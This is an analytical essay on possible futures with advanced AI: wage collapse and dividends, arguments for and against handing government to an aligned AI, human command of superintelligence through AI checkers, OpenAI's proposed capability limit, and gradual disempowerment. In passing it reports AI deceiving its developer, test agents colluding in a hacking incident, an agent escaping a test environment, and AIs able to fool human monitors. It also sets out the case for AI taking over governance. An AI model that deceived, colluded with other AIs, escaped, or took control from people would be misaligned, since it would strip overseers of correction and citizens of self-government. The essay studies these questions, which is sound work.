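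An Anthropic policy paper cites scenarios by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which output doubles and wages collapse. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the build-up of capital. As long as some necessary tasks need people, more machines make those people more valuable, and their pay rises. Once machines can do every task, nobody will pay a person more than the machine costs. An electrician who charges $300 a day can't compete with a robot that does the same work for $20 and gets cheaper the next year. The 8% who keep their jobs in AI 2040 presumably either have customers who want a human or do work that the law requires a human to do.

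Everyone else could live on transfers, income from property, or both. A transfer such as the citizen's dividend reaches everyone at once, but politicians can cut it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and in 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half to save money. Alaskans mostly did not depend on the dividend, and they could vote on it. Shares in companies or in a national fund are harder to take away, but some people will sell theirs when they are short of cash. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers both taxes on capital and wider ownership of it. Voters may be more willing than economists to support large transfers. Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that experts strongly favoured narrow measures such as retraining, while the general public also supported a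 job guarantee and a universal basic income.

What people own when wages end could permanently determine how rich they are compared with others. Today a nurse with $10,000 in savings can double that within a year or two by working extra shifts. Without wages, a family's wealth depends on how much it started with, what it earns on that, and how much it spends. Suppose one family owns a hundred times as much as another, and both families' investments double every year. The richer family spends a tenth of its gains, while the poorer one needs half to pay its bills. After seven years the richer family owns more than 500 times as much.

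Thomas Piketty wrote that wealth tends to concentrate over generations. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that he was wrong about the past, because workers were always needed to run the machines and so shared in the gains. But they think his claim will hold in the future if AI and robots can replace workers entirely, because the rich save more and can buy into the best private companies, which most savers cannot. Trammell and Patel expect a steep tax on capital to be the main way to prevent extreme inequality. The tax would have to be worldwide, because owners could otherwise move their capital elsewhere.

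Their conclusion depends on machines replacing nearly all labour, which AI 2040 also assumes. It would matter less to most people if they received a large dividend. If everyone received more each year than an ordinary household now saves in a lifetime, it would hardly matter who had started with $10,000 and who with $100,000. The lasting gap would be between most people and the few who owned large stakes in chip makers, AI companies or land.

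AI Futures extend the problem to space in an epilogue. People receive claims on distant galaxies and may sell them, so those who were rich on Earth before superintelligence end up owning much of the universe. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses a suggestion from the scenario's supplement on space that every probe should carry an AI to enforce property rights. A distribution of wealth from the 2030s could then last for millions of years. Critics compare the scheme to Russia in the 1990s, where ordinary citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few men took control. They suggest banning the sale of such claims or leaving most of space for later generations to divide. AI Futures also raise the option of handing out a tenth now and another tenth after a century. That seems much wiser, since it deprives nobody alive of anything they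 could use.

### The handover of 2040, and the committee in AI 2027

Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that AI is aligned, governments give it what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Humans keep the policy layer, so the American president and China's leader still make everyday decisions, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and would refuse to fire them for someone attempting a coup. AI Futures wants this because by then the biggest remaining dangers, such as war or a broken deal, come from people.

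Parliaments could still debate schools and taxes much as they do now, but the AI would decide whether an order is ordinary policy or the start of a coup. This step is much harder to undo than anything else in the plan, because a government that later wanted the missiles back might look exactly like the threat the AI was there to stop.

In the story, superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander says this is partly for the sake of the narrative, and that if the AIs ask to wait until 2100 to be sure, people should let them. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports that the AI Futures Project would prefer a slower handover than the one in the scenario. The group is less cautious about what happens after the handover. Asked why the epilogue has human delegates bargaining over space when the AIs could work out the right answer, it replied that in practice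 people should mostly be handing such questions to the AIs by then. It also admitted that AI might not be good at philosophy by default, and wished it had thought about that more carefully.

Some of the same people had already described a very different kind of success in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast with two endings. In the "race" ending, AI kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the leading American company notices that its AI is deceiving it, returns to a safer design, and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of company executives and government officials. Most people lose their jobs and receive a generous basic income. Manhattan penthouses become even harder to afford, but poverty and many diseases disappear.

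An ordinary week in the AI 2027 ending where alignment worked could look much like one in AI 2040, but control over the payments differs. In AI 2027 the committee could stop them, and nobody outside it could do much about that. In AI 2040 elected governments set the dividend, and dozens of companies in several countries sell similar AIs under rules that Kokotajlo compares to the ingredient labels on food. AI Futures now describe AI 2027 as having predicted "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power", which makes even the ending where alignment worked a failure by their own description.

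### Whether governments would agree to it

The loudest objection in Mowshowitz's collection of reactions to Plan A is that superintelligence is not coming soon, so there is no reason to slow it down. He agrees that anyone who believes this should oppose the plan. Other critics said that America would never do it, or that China wouldn't. One critic could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country. Another thought China might accept equality with America in AI but never a deal that kept America ahead.

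AI Futures answers that China is losing the race, so a forced tie would be in its interest. Kokotajlo also points to the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union planned military operations together while Soviet spies were stealing atomic bomb secrets. The comparison shows that rivals who distrust each other can cooperate closely. It is less helpful for working out how to start cooperating, because Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union, and nothing comparable has yet pushed Washington and Beijing together over AI. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

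A reader of the announcement objected that if voters fear AI and dislike the companies that make it, a presidential candidate could promise to seize those companies. The United States has laws for taking control of industry in an emergency, and it once banned alcohol. Nationalisation would be easier to explain in a campaign speech than a system of open research and data centres in Mongolia. It would also give one government control of all the best AI, which is close to the outcome AI Futures most want to avoid. They expect the leading companies to oppose Plan A too, since those companies would lose the most power.

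Another critic doubted that officials could police research, even with the deal in place. In the critic's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data, and its model then seems slightly better. By the time the American regulator raises the matter, three other companies have copied the method. The president is busy with a war, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a small improvement. The critic argued that it would be simpler to destroy chips and factories, because they are physical objects. AI Futures replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, except that it would give an advantage to anyone with a hidden stock of chips.

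The technologist Ramez Naam objects more to the plan's methods than to its aims, because he thinks the methods violate the spirit of constitutional protections for speech and privacy. Mowshowitz replies that the United States accepted much harsher restrictions during the COVID pandemic without becoming a dictatorship. He also notes that few people in January 2020 would have predicted the lockdowns or the trillions of dollars in payments that followed. The pandemic comparison is a good answer to anyone who says such a deal could never happen, but it answers Naam less well because governments lifted the pandemic rules within a few years, and Plan A's controls would have to last at least ten.

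AI Futures doesn't claim to have solved these problems. The day after publication, Larsen wrote that the group still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy, and asked others to work out rival plans in equal detail. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments carry out Plan A. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but thinks every alternative is worse.

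### Whether the economy could grow that fast

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas agree that AI's abilities are exploding, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they call economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They think 4 or 5% is more reasonable, and that would already be huge. They add that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario.

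AI 2040 forecasts much faster growth than any of these. Its economics supplement projects growth of 50% in 2032, even with a cap on computing power, according to Windfall Trust's newsletter *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*. The newsletter also reports that critics dispute how much extra progress automated research would bring and how quickly firms would adopt it. One reader who installs AI systems for a living also questioned the speed of adoption, saying that as the models have improved, customers have needed more people to deal with liability, purchasing rules and unwritten knowledge.

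AI Futures reply that AI in the 2030s would replace workers, whereas today's AI only assists them. Robots would also build more robots, as in the industrial explosion that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. That explains how the stock of machines could double in a year, but bottlenecks such as courts, building permits and clinical trials could still limit the output people want. The scenario relies on AI advisers and frightened voters to remove many of these obstacles, which is more a prediction about politics than about technology.

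Mowshowitz thinks the growth figures are too optimistic but says the plan would still work if growth were much lower. That is true of the safety measures, because inspecting data centres and publishing research would be just as useful in an economy growing by 5% a year, provided superintelligence was on its way.

The promise that everyone will be rich depends heavily on how fast the economy grows. At the growth rate in AI 2040, replacing everybody's wages takes 0.4% of output, so even a selfish government could afford to be generous. At 5% growth it takes 45%, more than American governments now spend on everything. If growth were that slow, AI would probably not have taken most jobs, so few countries would need to replace all wages. The dangerous case lies in between, with AI good enough to push down the pay of tens of millions of people while output grows at 5 or 10% a year. Families would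 then need the dividend years before the economy could easily pay for it, and the rich would have a strong incentive to fight the tax.

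## Who governs once AI is aligned: people or the AI

In AI 2040, people and AI divide the work of government. An AI guards the nuclear missiles, and politicians keep control of schools and taxes. Some people would give an aligned AI far more power, while others want humans to be able to overrule it on everything.

A handover is the deliberate transfer of decisions about humanity's future from people to AI. It differs from an AI takeover because people choose it, and from an AI-enabled coup because it does not put a small group in charge. In November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly rejected the idea. But *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that many people in San Francisco's AI industry see it as one of the better outcomes available. Teslo had moved there only three weeks earlier, so this is an impression from conversations. One employee of a large AI lab told her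 that handover was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other option once superintelligence existed.

### From night watchman to "God"

Scott Alexander defended handover in *Against Against Handover*, an October 2026 essay that describes five versions of it. They range from a limited guardianship to an AI free to run the world as it sees fit.

A limited AI guardian, or night watchman, would prevent a few disasters and otherwise leave people alone. If those disasters were engineered pandemics, nuclear war and unsafe AI, it would need to see into every laboratory that could make a dangerous virus and have enough force to stop an army. Most people might never notice it. Parliaments would still set taxes, courts would still try burglars, and voters would still be free to make bad choices.

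It is hard to decide what belongs on the list, and a guardian that interprets its instructions broadly becomes a government. For example, a guardian against pandemics has to judge whether a vaccine laboratory that studies dangerous viruses is a threat, and a guardian against war has to judge whether a naval blockade counts as war.

In a larger handover, AI could run the public administration under laws that people pass. A family would deal with an AI tax office and perhaps an AI judge, but a minister could still lose the next election over an unpopular tax. In an even larger handover, AI would also write the laws, and people would vote only on goals. Voters could ask for shorter hospital queues, and the AI would decide how to shorten them and who should pay.

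Alexander calls his fifth version "God". In the passage Teslo quotes, he imagines that people have built a godlike AI and are satisfied that it is fully aligned. He would then rather let it choose a direction for itself and humanity, and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo thinks Alexander favours this version, though she is not sure she has understood him correctly.

If the AI governed, nobody could say in advance what an ordinary week would be like, because the AI would decide. It might abolish countries, or it might conclude that people are happiest running their own affairs and change almost nothing. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, an essay against handover, hopes that a machine given such power would remember people's objections and return it. People would then govern themselves again, but only for as long as the AI allowed it.

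### The state as a service

One argument for handover treats the state as a service that machines may take over like any other:

1. A state exists to provide things people need, such as safety, fair courts and help in hard times.
2. What matters about a service is how well it works, so people should let machines provide it if machines do it better.
3. An aligned superintelligence would provide the state's services better than politicians and officials do.
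4. So people should let it run the state.

Supporters of putting AI in charge often compare it to self-driving cars, according to *Scoop*, an Axios report on the debate (Mills, 2026). They say that once the cars have proved statistically safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all. By the same reasoning, once AI has proved better than people at preventing disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, to keep humans in charge.

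The comparison with cars works because everyone wants fewer deaths per million miles, and a city can count them. Much of what a state does has no such agreed measure. A council with one empty field can build homes on it or keep it as a park. A brilliant planner could do either more cheaply, but skill at planning doesn't settle which one the town should have. Elections settle that, if only roughly. A state has to decide what people want as well as deliver it, and the first premise leaves out the deciding. A defender of handover could answer that an AI would consult every resident and find a better compromise than any council. That is probably true for a field, but it is less convincing when people disagree about whose interests count, for example whether farm animals or people not yet born should have a say.

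The second premise holds best for services that people can leave, such as taxis. Citizens who are unhappy with their army cannot switch to another one. They accept a human government's monopoly on force partly because voters can remove politicians and soldiers can refuse orders. An AI government would need something to replace those checks, and a complete handover leaves little room for one.

The third premise is nearly true by definition if "aligned" means that the AI would govern well. The problem is then knowing whether a particular AI is aligned, and Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish this. An AI that had settled ten million tax disputes fairly would have given very good evidence of how it handles tax disputes. But it would never have been able to seize the state, so its record would be much weaker evidence of what it would do once it could. Researchers would have to learn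 that some other way, such as by studying the AI's internal workings.

The argument therefore makes a good case for automating much of administration under human law. It supports the "God" conclusion only if people's wish to decide for themselves counts for little when the results would be better if they didn't. Dario Amodei rejects that premise. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he compares this reasoning with old arguments for autocracy and says that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

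Alexander's condition suggests the reply that a fully aligned AI would know how much people value governing themselves and would leave them as much self-government as they really wanted. That is a good answer for people who see self-government as one good to be weighed against others, such as health and safety, but it won't satisfy those who think they have a right to govern themselves, because a right does not depend on a ruler's good judgment.

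### A chief executive who cannot follow her company's work

In the rival picture, people stay in command of AI that is much cleverer than they are. *What Success Might Look Like*, a LessWrong scenario first published on the Substack Working Through AI, describes one morning in such a world. Alice runs a company that maintains a superintelligence called SuperMind. Her assistant, Bob, is one of billions of copies of SuperMind. She can't understand the details of what her company does, but she is supposed to be meaningfully in control of it.

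A global institution led by humans sets the core rules for nearly all powerful AIs. Some are strict laws that no user can override, such as never making a dangerous pathogen. Others are looser guidelines, such as being kind. Within the laws, an AI's main aim is to follow human instructions. It is also trained to seek good feedback from people without trying to manipulate them. Reviewers judge its actions again long afterwards, because an AI that aimed only to please people in the moment would learn to flatter them.

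The scenario distinguishes three kinds of goal that developers could give an AI. A static goal is a fixed definition of what is good, which the AI follows for ever. With a semi-static goal, people fix a procedure that the AI uses to work out what is good. With a dynamic goal, people can keep changing what the AI aims at, even when it is strongly convinced they are wrong. *What Success Might Look Like* prefers the dynamic kind because human values are vague and keep changing. People could also adopt a static goal later if they found a good one, whereas starting with a bad one might leave them no chance to correct it.

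Bob spends the night studying the company's latest research and working out how to explain it. AIs built by a different company check his plans and question his intentions. Before Alice wakes up, a human called Charlie logs on. Charlie's job is to ask important AIs what they are doing and tell them what he thinks of it. Alice then has breakfast, looks at a dashboard for each department, and spends several hours in a presentation that Bob changes as she asks questions. They settle on a few decisions, which she thinks about over lunch.

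Most people's lives are less important than Alice's. AI creates all the wealth in this world, so an ordinary person gets no status from a job. People have to invent another way to earn it, perhaps something like a very advanced version of the online game World of Warcraft. Countries still exist, but only a few have real power. A large part of the population fears AI and wishes none of this had happened. So even this success preserves only part of ordinary life. Humanity as a whole still makes the final decisions, but a bus driver who has lost their job to AI may not feel any more in control than if a benevolent AI governed.

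### Directing work that nobody can check

The scenario uses an example from the comedy sketch *The Expert*. Clients ask an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some transparent. This is impossible, and the clients don't see why. They should have told him what the drawing was for and let him propose a design. In the same way, Alice should give orders about things she understands. She can't judge the design of the vast data centre her company is building inside a mountain range, but she can ask whether it will leave the nearest village short of water.

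*What Success Might Look Like* argues that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. People can often tell when a product is broken, for example, even if they could never make one. The argument holds when the result appears soon and affects the person judging, as when a patient knows whether a knee has stopped hurting. But a new way of teaching children to read may take twenty years to show its full effects, and a store for nuclear waste may take a thousand. For decisions like these, people would have to rely on an AI's forecast, and only another AI could check it properly.

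AI checkers would help a great deal if they made different mistakes. If three checkers each caught 90% of bad plans and their failures were independent, all three would miss only one bad plan in a thousand. But if they shared a blind spot covering 5% of bad plans, they would miss at least fifty times as many, and adding a fourth checker with the same blind spot would not help. Using AIs from another company is a sensible precaution, but companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models would probably still share some blind spots.

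The checkers also have to be willing to report each other. AIs working side by side can join in each other's misconduct instead of stopping it, as hundreds of OpenAI's test agents did in the July 2026 hacking. Agents with Bob's training might behave better.

Alice is also short of time. If each copy of SuperMind worked at a hundred times human speed, it would do 800 hours of work, or about twenty working weeks, while she slept for eight hours. She could set the company's direction but could review at most a tiny fraction of the work. In the scenario, she could stop trying and nothing would go wrong for a long time, but if everyone in her position did so, the system would eventually fail. The safeguard is that Bob would be annoyed and might file a complaint about her.

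It also acknowledges that an AI that wanted to deceive Charlie would succeed. His conversations are supposed to keep the AIs attached to human approval so that they don't want to deceive him. Human command therefore depends on AIs wanting humans to command them. The strict laws, which no individual can order an AI to break, also do much of what a night watchman would do. The two pictures differ most clearly when people and AI disagree. If the AI were certain that everyone should have a treatment for ageing, and people voted to stop it, Alice's AI would stop, while Alexander's "God" would do whatever it judged best.

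### OpenAI's limit on the gap

Alice's difficulties grow with the gap between her and SuperMind. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose limiting that gap in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

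Under the proposal, AI companies would agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and the limit could rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Before passing each new threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The rules would apply to every leading company so that careful ones don't fall behind. OpenAI says it paused work on its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a test environment, and that it lost ground to competitors as a result.

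As a common measure the company suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 over those two words, which is equivalent, on average, to choosing between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

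Unlike the limits on computation in MIRI's draft treaty, a limit on perplexity wouldn't have to keep falling as training became more efficient, because it applies to the finished model. But inspectors could measure perplexity only after at least part of the training had happened, which may be late for a dangerous model.

Perplexity is also an awkward way to compare AI with people. Language models have been better than people at predicting text for years, so a limit could not be the human score plus some margin. Researchers would have to work out which scores correspond to which abilities, and that relationship could change. A company could also get much more out of a model without changing its perplexity, by giving it better tools or more time to think, or by running a million copies of it, and these are the things that would make Alice's company hard to follow.

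Constantin notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not. Downes (2026), in a comment on the post also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism is too harsh on the principle, since a speed limit that rises when roads improve is still a limit, but it is fair to the current proposal, because a limit without a number or an inspector doesn't yet restrict anyone. OpenAI leaves it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In 2023 the company wrote in *governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should decide the bounds for AI democratically, and that it did not yet know how to design a process for this.

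### Consent

Teslo objects that handover has no obvious place for the consent of most of humanity, and that it is hard to see what democracy would mean afterwards. Supporters could propose a worldwide vote. But if 60% of the world's 8 billion people voted in favour, with children counted on their parents' side, 3.2 billion people would live under a government they had rejected. People who lose an election normally get another chance a few years later, but after a complete handover there might be no later vote, and people born afterwards would have had no say at all.

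Supporters can also point out that hardly anyone alive today voted for their country's constitution, but most constitutions can be amended, and people do amend them. A handover that people could revoke would be much more like a constitution than an irrevocable handover would. Voters could also consent more easily to a night watchman, because they could read a short list of forbidden things and understand what they were accepting. Nobody could know what they were agreeing to if they asked an AI to arrange the world as it saw fit.

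Teslo also asks how people would stay useful to one another if AI did all the work. This is a good objection to many accounts of success, but it isn't really about who governs, because Alice's fellow citizens have the same problem even though humans are in charge.

### Striving, and permanent losers

Zhou values what people make of themselves by trying. He has spent years developing his own writing style and is proud that Claude Fable 5.2 can now often recognise him from unpublished essays or from ten or twelve chat messages. By contrast, a friend of his asked Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of Pokémon Blue, a game the friend had never run, and had a new world record within a couple of days. Zhou wants a future that lets people perfect themselves, not one that solves all their problems for them.

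The Pokémon record was broken without any AI governing anyone, so keeping humans in command would not protect this kind of achievement. But handing government to an AI does threaten political effort. Someone who spends thirty years campaigning for prison reform needs the campaign to be able to decide something. Under a "God" AI, the campaigner could only make requests. A "night watchman" AI would leave prison reform to people, though the campaigner might still lose as often as before.

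Zhou's deeper objection is that perfect alignment is impossible, because every mind, human or artificial, and every society is a coalition of competing wills that cannot all win. A permanent peace would therefore leave some of them as permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. Suppose half a country wants to dam a river for cheap power and the other half wants to keep it wild. Today the losing side can try again after the next election. If an AI settled the matter for good, that side would never get another chance, however carefully the AI had weighed its interests.

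A supporter of handover could reply that an aligned AI would see that people value such contests and so keep them open, for example by reopening the question of the river every ten years. Supporters also need only an AI that governs well enough, not one that pleases everybody, and human governments are far from perfect too. These replies weaken Zhou's case against the gentler forms of handover, but they don't answer his point that nobody should have absolute power. Even a night-watchman AI would have to be stronger than every army to prevent a war. The world's armies now answer to many governments, and the people in them can refuse orders, so no single error of judgment can misdirect them all.

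### Whether handover is inevitable

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in an October lecture that the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes more and more control of companies and governing bodies (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He thinks many people accept this future only because they believe it is inevitable, without agreeing that it is good. He later published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

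Ball's evidence is that the believers have been wrong about speed. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, he argues, they would have predicted far more unemployment and far less human influence than people actually see. This is a reason to distrust their timing, but it is weaker evidence about where things end up, since slow change can lead to the same outcome. The Harvard Crimson also reports that Ball admitted he could be wrong. If companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete those run by people, he said, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

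An OpenAI employee who writes as roon has given a reason to expect that. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes roon's remark that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that betting on machines has been the best predictor of success for decades. In roon's view, organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to the technology, whatever their original goals. The same could happen to Alice, because a rival who skipped the three-hour presentation and let the AIs decide everything would move faster, and customers might not care who made the decisions.

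*What Success Might Look Like* answers this with a global institution that polices companies that stop trying to understand their AIs, and with AIs that strongly disapprove of such companies. Human control then no longer depends on each chief executive's willpower. But someone has to build that institution while the race is still going on. Teslo, in remarks that Mowshowitz also quotes, says that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. If they are right about themselves, their belief that the race is inevitable helps make it so, and a law could change what they think is possible.

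### Whether human command could last

Mowshowitz does not like handover either, but he thinks the alternatives he has seen all involve something worse or would quickly collapse. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. He accuses AI companies of talking about democracy in the hope that people, with help from wiser AIs, will find a solution later.

He discusses a serious attempt at an alternative by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who would use AI to monitor and control other AI. Barak would also keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones so that the misaligned ones never become strong enough to endanger the world. That requires a cap on how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. OpenAI's proposal attempts such a cap but also lacks a good way to set or enforce it. More information would be a start, and Apollo Research, which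 tests AI systems for deception, wants governments to require AI companies to report how much of their own work they have automated.

The weight of Mowshowitz's objection depends on how unstable human control would be. Suppose people are 95% sure that an AI is aligned and could either hand over control now or keep it for ten years while they learn more. Suppose also that losing control by accident would be as bad as handing it to a misaligned AI.

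| Yearly chance that human control breaks down | Chance it lasts ten years | Confidence people would need after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | More than 100%, so waiting never pays |
| 0.5% | 95% | About 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 99% | About 96% |

On these assumptions, people should hand control to the AI now if human control is as fragile as in the top row. If it is as sturdy as in the bottom row, waiting is better if ten years of research would raise their confidence by at least about one percentage point. The figures leave out the value of self-government itself, so anyone who cares about it would wait longer. They also assume that people know how confident they should be. Overconfidence is much more dangerous when people are about to hand over control than when they wait, because waiting gives them time to discover that they were wrong.

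Mowshowitz is right that nobody has shown human command over superintelligence could last. A ban on building it isn't obviously more stable, since it would have to be enforced permanently, and nobody has shown that it could be. Handing control to the AI looks stable mainly because people would have so little power to end it.

### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that executives at other companies were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. In the report's narrower, more detailed account, people familiar with internal discussions described a consensus among some employees that humanity would hand over authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, as long as it was done safely. Mills also mentioned an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, about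 a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control of AI and that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day. According to Castro, he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI and wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He said Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it do a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He was also willing to slow or stop automation in some cases, for instance when AI helps build the next generation of AI without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its report.

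Amodei's distinction explains much of the evidence against him. Mills cites a February interview in which Amodei said people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. That fits a self-driving car, and Amodei has also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Mills also cites the suggestion in Amodei's 2024 essay that AI systems might one day distribute resources. That does sound like governing, but the essay mentioned the idea without endorsing it.

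The line between doing a task and governing is not always clear, though. A benefits office may require claimants to make a reasonable effort to find work. An AI that decides every claim itself is doing a task, but it is also deciding what "reasonable" means for millions of people, which is a political question. Officials could keep that decision by writing a precise rule or hearing appeals themselves. If they did neither, a country could move a long way towards handover without anybody proposing it.

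Commentators disagreed about whether to believe Amodei. Mowshowitz found that Amodei's denial matched his other public statements, and doubted that the old slide had gone through full corporate approval. He also thought that "top AI executives" in the Axios report largely meant OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's own writing and from much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Both could be partly right, because a chief executive's position can differ from his colleagues' opinions. The anonymous sources are decent evidence that some people at Anthropic favour handover, but weak evidence that the company plans one.

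Amodei accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products as before. Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month, and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had also rejected it. Amodei had a point about the products, since all three companies, including his own, sell AI that does more and more work without a person checking each step. A better test of a company's commitment to human control than any statement would be whether it slows down when its staff can no longer follow what its AI is doing, even if its competitors do not.

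### What the public thinks

Williams describes handover as extremely unpopular with the general public, citing Teslo's post *Building an unpopular world*. He reports that Teslo puts support at 30 to 40% among people who work on AI safety, and higher inside the AI companies. Those figures are her own estimate, so the exact gap between the public and people who work on AI safety is uncertain, but a large one is easy to believe. Politicians have started to notice it. Mills quotes Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, who said that God gave dominion over the Earth to people, "not to robots, not to agents".

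Other polls about AI are a poor substitute for asking people about handover. Castro cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. People on either side of these questions could support or oppose having an AI run the tax office. A November survey from USC Annenberg is closer to the subject, as it found broad support for more oversight of AI. But people can want oversight because they distrust the companies, without having thought about who should govern once AI is trustworthy.

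Survey results would depend heavily on the wording of the question, because the versions of handover differ so much. Most people would probably say no if asked whether AI should control humanity's future. Some of the same people might say yes to an AI that could only block a nuclear launch by a president attempting a coup. A useful survey would ask about each power separately and say whether people could take it back. It would also need to ask respondents to suppose that experts had shown the AI to be aligned, since Alexander defends "God" only on that condition. Many would refuse to suppose it, and the survey should record that too, because a government that wanted to hand over power would have to persuade those people first.

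## Obedient AI and the gradual loss of human influence

People could reject every proposal to hand control to AI and still lose most of their influence. Suppose every AI does exactly what its user asks. A retailer asks for lower costs, and its AI replaces the warehouse staff. A tax office asks for fewer errors, so its AI takes over the assessments. A teenager asks for something funny and gets better jokes than any human comedian writes. All of them are satisfied, but after thirty years hardly any institution needs people for anything important. This is called gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture without any AI revolt.

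### How institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues set out the argument in January 2025, in six steps:

1. Markets, governments and other large institutions serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the institutions depend on human work and thought.
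3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble spreads between institutions, because money buys political influence and laws affect who makes money.
6. If all the institutions drift away from people's interests together, people end up unable to command resources or affect what happens.

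People have influence when others need their work. This is easy to overlook because it has been true in every society. A general who orders troops to fire on a crowd needs the troops to agree, and a company that treats its engineers badly loses the best of them. Nobody designed these checks and no court enforces them. If obedient machines did the soldiers' and engineers' work, the general and the company would no longer depend on people who could refuse or quit.

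David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours that the process starts when people become unemployable, and that many listeners stop agreeing with him at that point. They cite comparative advantage, the argument for lasting jobs that Amodei has also come to doubt. Duvenaud accepts that in principle comparative advantage would keep people employable at some wage, but thinks the argument eventually breaks down. The theory would still hold if that wage were a dollar a day, which nobody could live on.

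People's influence could shrink well before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will first face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants. For example, a law firm might win more clients because its lawyers let the assistant decide which arguments matter. Firms whose lawyers insist on their own judgment would then lose business. Every lawyer in the city may still have a job, but their values would affect the work less, and unemployment statistics would not show the change.

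Governments depend on people partly for taxes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state funded by AI companies with a rentier state, which is funded by oil or another resource instead of its citizens' work. Such a state has less reason to look after its people. The paper exaggerates when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since the two Gulf monarchies provide many of their citizens with public jobs and free health care. The comparison is better evidence about power than about poverty, because Saudis cannot vote their government out. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has stayed one. That supports the paper's main recommendation, to tax tokens (the units of text that AI models process) before governments lose their incentive to care about citizens. But Norway still needs Norwegians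 to run its hospitals and its army, so its example doesn't show whether a democracy would last if the state no longer needed its citizens' work.

Culture has had a similar check. A belief that stopped people from working or raising children tended to die out with the people who held it. If machines did all the producing, a society could keep running whatever its members believed. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rejects much of the argument but calls this a great point. (Davidson also co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*.)

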